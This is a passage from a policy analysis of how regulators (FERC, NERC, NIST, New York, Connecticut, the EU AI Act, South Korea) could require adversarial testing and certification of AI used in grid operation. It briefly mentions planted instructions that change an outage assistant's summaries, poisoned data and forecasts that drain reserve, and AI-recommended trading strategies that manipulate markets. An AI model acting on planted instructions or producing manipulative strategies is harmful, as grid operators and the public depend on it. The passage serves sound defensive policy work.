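| Comparisons of planning models with the grid's actual behaviour, under MOD-033 | These cover simulations of the grid, and nobody tries to manipulate the inputs |

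The last two are still useful precedents because they show that NERC can require operators to check the quality of a calculation as well as the security of the computer that runs it. FERC could direct NERC to extend such checks to AI.

The main objection to a mandatory standard is the time it would take. NERC submitted the virtualization standards in 2024, FERC approved them in 2026, and they take effect in 2028. A standard that listed particular attacks on language models would probably be out of date before anyone had to comply. NERC could avoid this by setting a required outcome, such as a limit on lost reserve, and requiring operators to update their threat models every year.

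### What FERC's 2026 audits found

Each year, FERC's staff audit several companies' compliance with the cybersecurity standards and publish general lessons without naming the companies. Their report on the 2026 audits came out on October 13, and one of its three lessons is about AI, which the staff call "super intelligence". According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, auditors increasingly found AI tools inside the networks that the standards protect. The companies generally had the tools under control but varied in how they handled the tools' access to important systems and information.

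The staff tied this lesson to three requirements of CIP-004-7, which cover granting access, removing it and controlling access to sensitive information. They matter for an outage assistant that can open restricted files. But an auditor can confirm that someone approved the assistant's access without learning whether a planted instruction can change its summaries.

The findings also barely address forecasts or security classifiers. The report's examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*. The report creates no new standard, and its recommendations beyond the existing standards are voluntary. The previous edition, FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), carried a notice that the staff's views do not bind the Commission.

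Another of the lessons concerns parent companies and contractors that controlled several companies' power plants from one place. Auditors found that together the plants met the criteria for medium impact, but each company had rated its own systems as low impact. Ampyx Cyber says the same could happen with an AI tool that gains access to more sites through a series of small updates, though it notes that FERC did not blame AI for the incorrect ratings.

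According to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), FERC's enforcement office advises energy traders to routinely audit AI-generated strategies and run them on historical market data to catch any that manipulate the market. Traders remain responsible if an AI recommends such a strategy. The advice does not apply to grid operation, but the law firm warns that ignoring it could count against a company in an investigation, so even voluntary guidance can put pressure on companies.

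FERC's commissioners also lead an annual technical conference on reliability (docket AD26-8-000 for 2026). They can use it to gather evidence about AI, but they would need a separate order to make NERC write a standard.

### NIST's planned profile

NIST cannot regulate grid operators, but it is preparing guidance that could supply some of the missing detail. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile that applies NIST's general AI framework to critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to help operators choose ways to manage risk and explain their requirements to developers.

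The concept note stresses a heightened need for adversarial robustness at every stage of an AI system's life, along with rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Its examples include monitoring systems that can withstand adversarial inputs and detect when conditions fall outside the range for which the systems were verified, and an optimisation tool that degrades gracefully and alerts its human supervisors. The invented operator's backup forecast serves a similar purpose.

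The April 2026 note is a plan and contains no test methods or pass marks. Even the finished profile will be voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. The same profile has to serve every critical infrastructure sector, so the electricity industry will probably have to add its own limits. Regional regulators also favour building on existing rules. Texas RE monitors compliance with NERC standards in the ERCOT region. Its presentation *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026) rates AI as a moderate risk and advises companies to fit it into NERC's existing frameworks.

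### New York and Connecticut

State commissions oversee local distribution and the prices that investor-owned utilities charge. They can require information from these utilities, set conditions on their service, and stop them from charging customers for a badly chosen product. They have less power over operators such as PJM, whose grids cross state borders. States can adopt their own reliability rules if these do not conflict with the federal standards. Section 215 specifically lets New York set stricter rules, as long as they do not make the grid less reliable elsewhere.

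On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on which types of AI they use and how they use them. The review covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reported that the first reports were due within 60 days and that the commission would use the information to decide what further regulation it needs. A state official described a possible AI failure or misconfiguration as a new category of risk.

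In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review of which AI systems utilities use, how much human oversight each has and what rules govern it. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that the request also covers outside vendors, metering and maintenance technology in power plants. The petition itself does not impose a duty on utilities.

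An operator can accurately report how it uses AI without having tested it. The invented operator could report that it uses machine learning for an hour-ahead forecast and that dispatchers can override it, but the report would leave out the 250 MW weakness if nobody had looked for it. Regulators still need this kind of inventory, because they can't choose which systems to test until they know which ones exist. New York could make its reports more useful by asking for the date of the last adversarial test, the threat model and the largest error the testers caused.

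### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) regulates AI systems directly, including those that vendors sell to grid operators. Most of its duties fall on the provider, which is normally the vendor. An operator that builds a tool for its own use is also a provider.

An AI system for the grid is high-risk if its intended use is as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An explanatory passage in the Act narrows this to systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. It also excludes components used only for cybersecurity. On that reading, common uses would probably fall as follows:

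| Use | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic switching to prevent overloads | Probably | It directly protects lines and transformers |
| Security classifier | Probably, if staff rely on it to detect danger | A missed danger could lead to equipment damage or a blackout |
| Hour-ahead load forecast | Unclear | An error can cause a shortage, but the operator needs a forecast for ordinary scheduling |
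| Summaries of past outages | Probably not | Staff can check the original records |
| Detector of computer intrusions | No, if that is its only purpose | The Act excludes components used only for cybersecurity |

The unclear status of forecasts is a serious gap because a manipulated forecast can use up the operating reserve. A provider can also argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider must document this argument, and the authorities can challenge it.

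Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned models, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

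Together, these articles come much closer to requiring adversarial tests than NERC's standards do, because a provider would struggle to show that its system resists adversarial inputs without testing it against some. But the Act doesn't prescribe a red team, a number of test runs or a maximum error in megawatts, so two providers could claim compliance after very different tests.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance, without an outside assessor, through a procedure called internal control. They check their quality system, technical documents and development process, then sign a declaration of conformity. The European Commission can require outside assessment for these systems in the future. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help a provider organise its work, but does not by itself prove compliance with the Act.

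These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date is August 2, 2028. The Act generally covers systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, so some older grid tools could remain exempt for years.

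The EU also has a network code on cybersecurity for electricity, in force since June 2024. While the AI Act mainly covers the system a provider builds, the code applies to companies, such as grid operators, whose failure could disrupt electricity flows between countries. These companies must assess their cyber risks every three years, apply common security controls and manage risks from suppliers. The most critical ones must also hold regular exercises based on cyberattacks. The code has no robustness test specifically for AI models, but an operator could include one in an exercise by simulating a false weather feed and measuring how much reserve remains.

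South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classes AI used in energy supply as high-impact if it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Providers of such AI must manage risks and arrange human oversight. They should also try to have it verified and certified in advance, though certification is not compulsory. Public bodies must give priority to certified products, which gives vendors a commercial reason to seek a certificate.

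### Four ways to organise the tests

Governments and the industry could choose from four basic designs:

| Design | Who decides whether a system passes | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The provider | The EU's rules for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure |
| Voluntary programme | A laboratory or industry group, if the vendor takes part | TAIGR |
| Accredited third-party certificate | An outside certifier, using a published standard | Component certificates under IEC 62443 |
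| Regulator-run test | A public authority or a laboratory working for it | No established example for grid AI |

Self-declaration is quick, and the provider can repeat it after every update, but it lets the company selling the product choose the threat model. Supporters can reply that a false declaration exposes the provider to penalties and that authorities can demand the evidence, but these safeguards work only if authorities inspect declarations. If they inspect 5% at random each year, a weak declaration has about a 77% chance of going uninspected for five years. Publishing the threat model and the largest error found would let buyers check the declaration as well.

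Voluntary programmes can start without a new law and change their methods as attacks change. Vendors may share more with a laboratory that wants to help them fix a problem than with a regulator that can fine them. But vendors with poor products can decline to take part, as they can with CyTRICS. Large buyers can reduce this problem by refusing to buy products that have not been through the programme, although a small utility acting alone has little influence over a vendor.

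An accredited certificate gives buyers an outside judgement they can compare across products, and accreditation offers some protection against incompetent or biased certifiers. But vendors usually pay for certification and can look for the most lenient certifier. Assigning certifiers at random would remove that choice. There is still no agreed standard for the robustness of grid AI, which is a harder problem. Certificates issued now would probably cover the management process, because standards exist for that.

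Of the four designs, only a regulator-run test could be imposed on an unwilling company, use confidential grid data and include an attack the vendor has not prepared for. The main objection is that a regulator could run too few tests. If it could run eight a year and had 200 systems to cover, it would test each one about once every 25 years. It could instead test only the 16 systems that act automatically, each once every two years.

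Regulators would also need testing skills. Texas RE's presentation included a small model that predicts which points on a grid are likely to have voltage problems. The model classified 38 of 45 points correctly but missed 5 of the 21 at risk, and Dziho lists the lack of equipment-failure scenarios among the model's limitations. The model was a teaching example, so its results don't measure Texas RE's ability, but Texas RE did report the misses separately from the overall accuracy.

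National laboratories could run the tests on a regulator's behalf. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* describes STAISYS, a Department of Energy and Sandia National Laboratories project to evaluate AI in simulated energy infrastructure. STAISYS is a research project, and a regulator would need legal authority to make companies submit their systems to similar tests. A regulator may also become reluctant to criticise a system it has passed, so a separate body could investigate failures.

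### When a certificate outlives the model

A certificate describes an AI system on the day it was tested, but the system often changes soon afterwards. Ampyx Cyber says the same of utilities' internal approvals, which rely on a tool staying roughly the same until the next review. The EU's AI Act lets outside assessors' certificates for its listed uses last up to four years, during which a model that retrains every night would go through about 1,460 versions.

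One option is to certify each version separately, but the invented operator could hardly pay for a new certificate every morning. Another is to approve certain changes in advance, as the AI Act does for systems that keep learning. Under the Act, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not require a new one. This makes nightly retraining practical, but its safety depends on how narrowly the provider described the changes. Permission to "update the model with new data" could allow retraining on poisoned readings. A much safer condition is that the new version must pass the operator's daily comparison with approved forecasts, because software can check this and reject a version that fails.

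Certifying the safeguard around the model is often better than certifying the model itself. A certifier could thoroughly test the software that keeps the hypothetical operator's AI forecast from falling too far below the backup, and issue a certificate that stays valid when the model is retrained.

Even that certificate can go out of date without any change to the software, because new data centres can make the backup forecast less accurate. The certificate should therefore specify the grid conditions it assumes, including the size of the largest customers whose demand can change suddenly. The certifier has no way of knowing when a new customer connects, so the operator would need a duty to report it.
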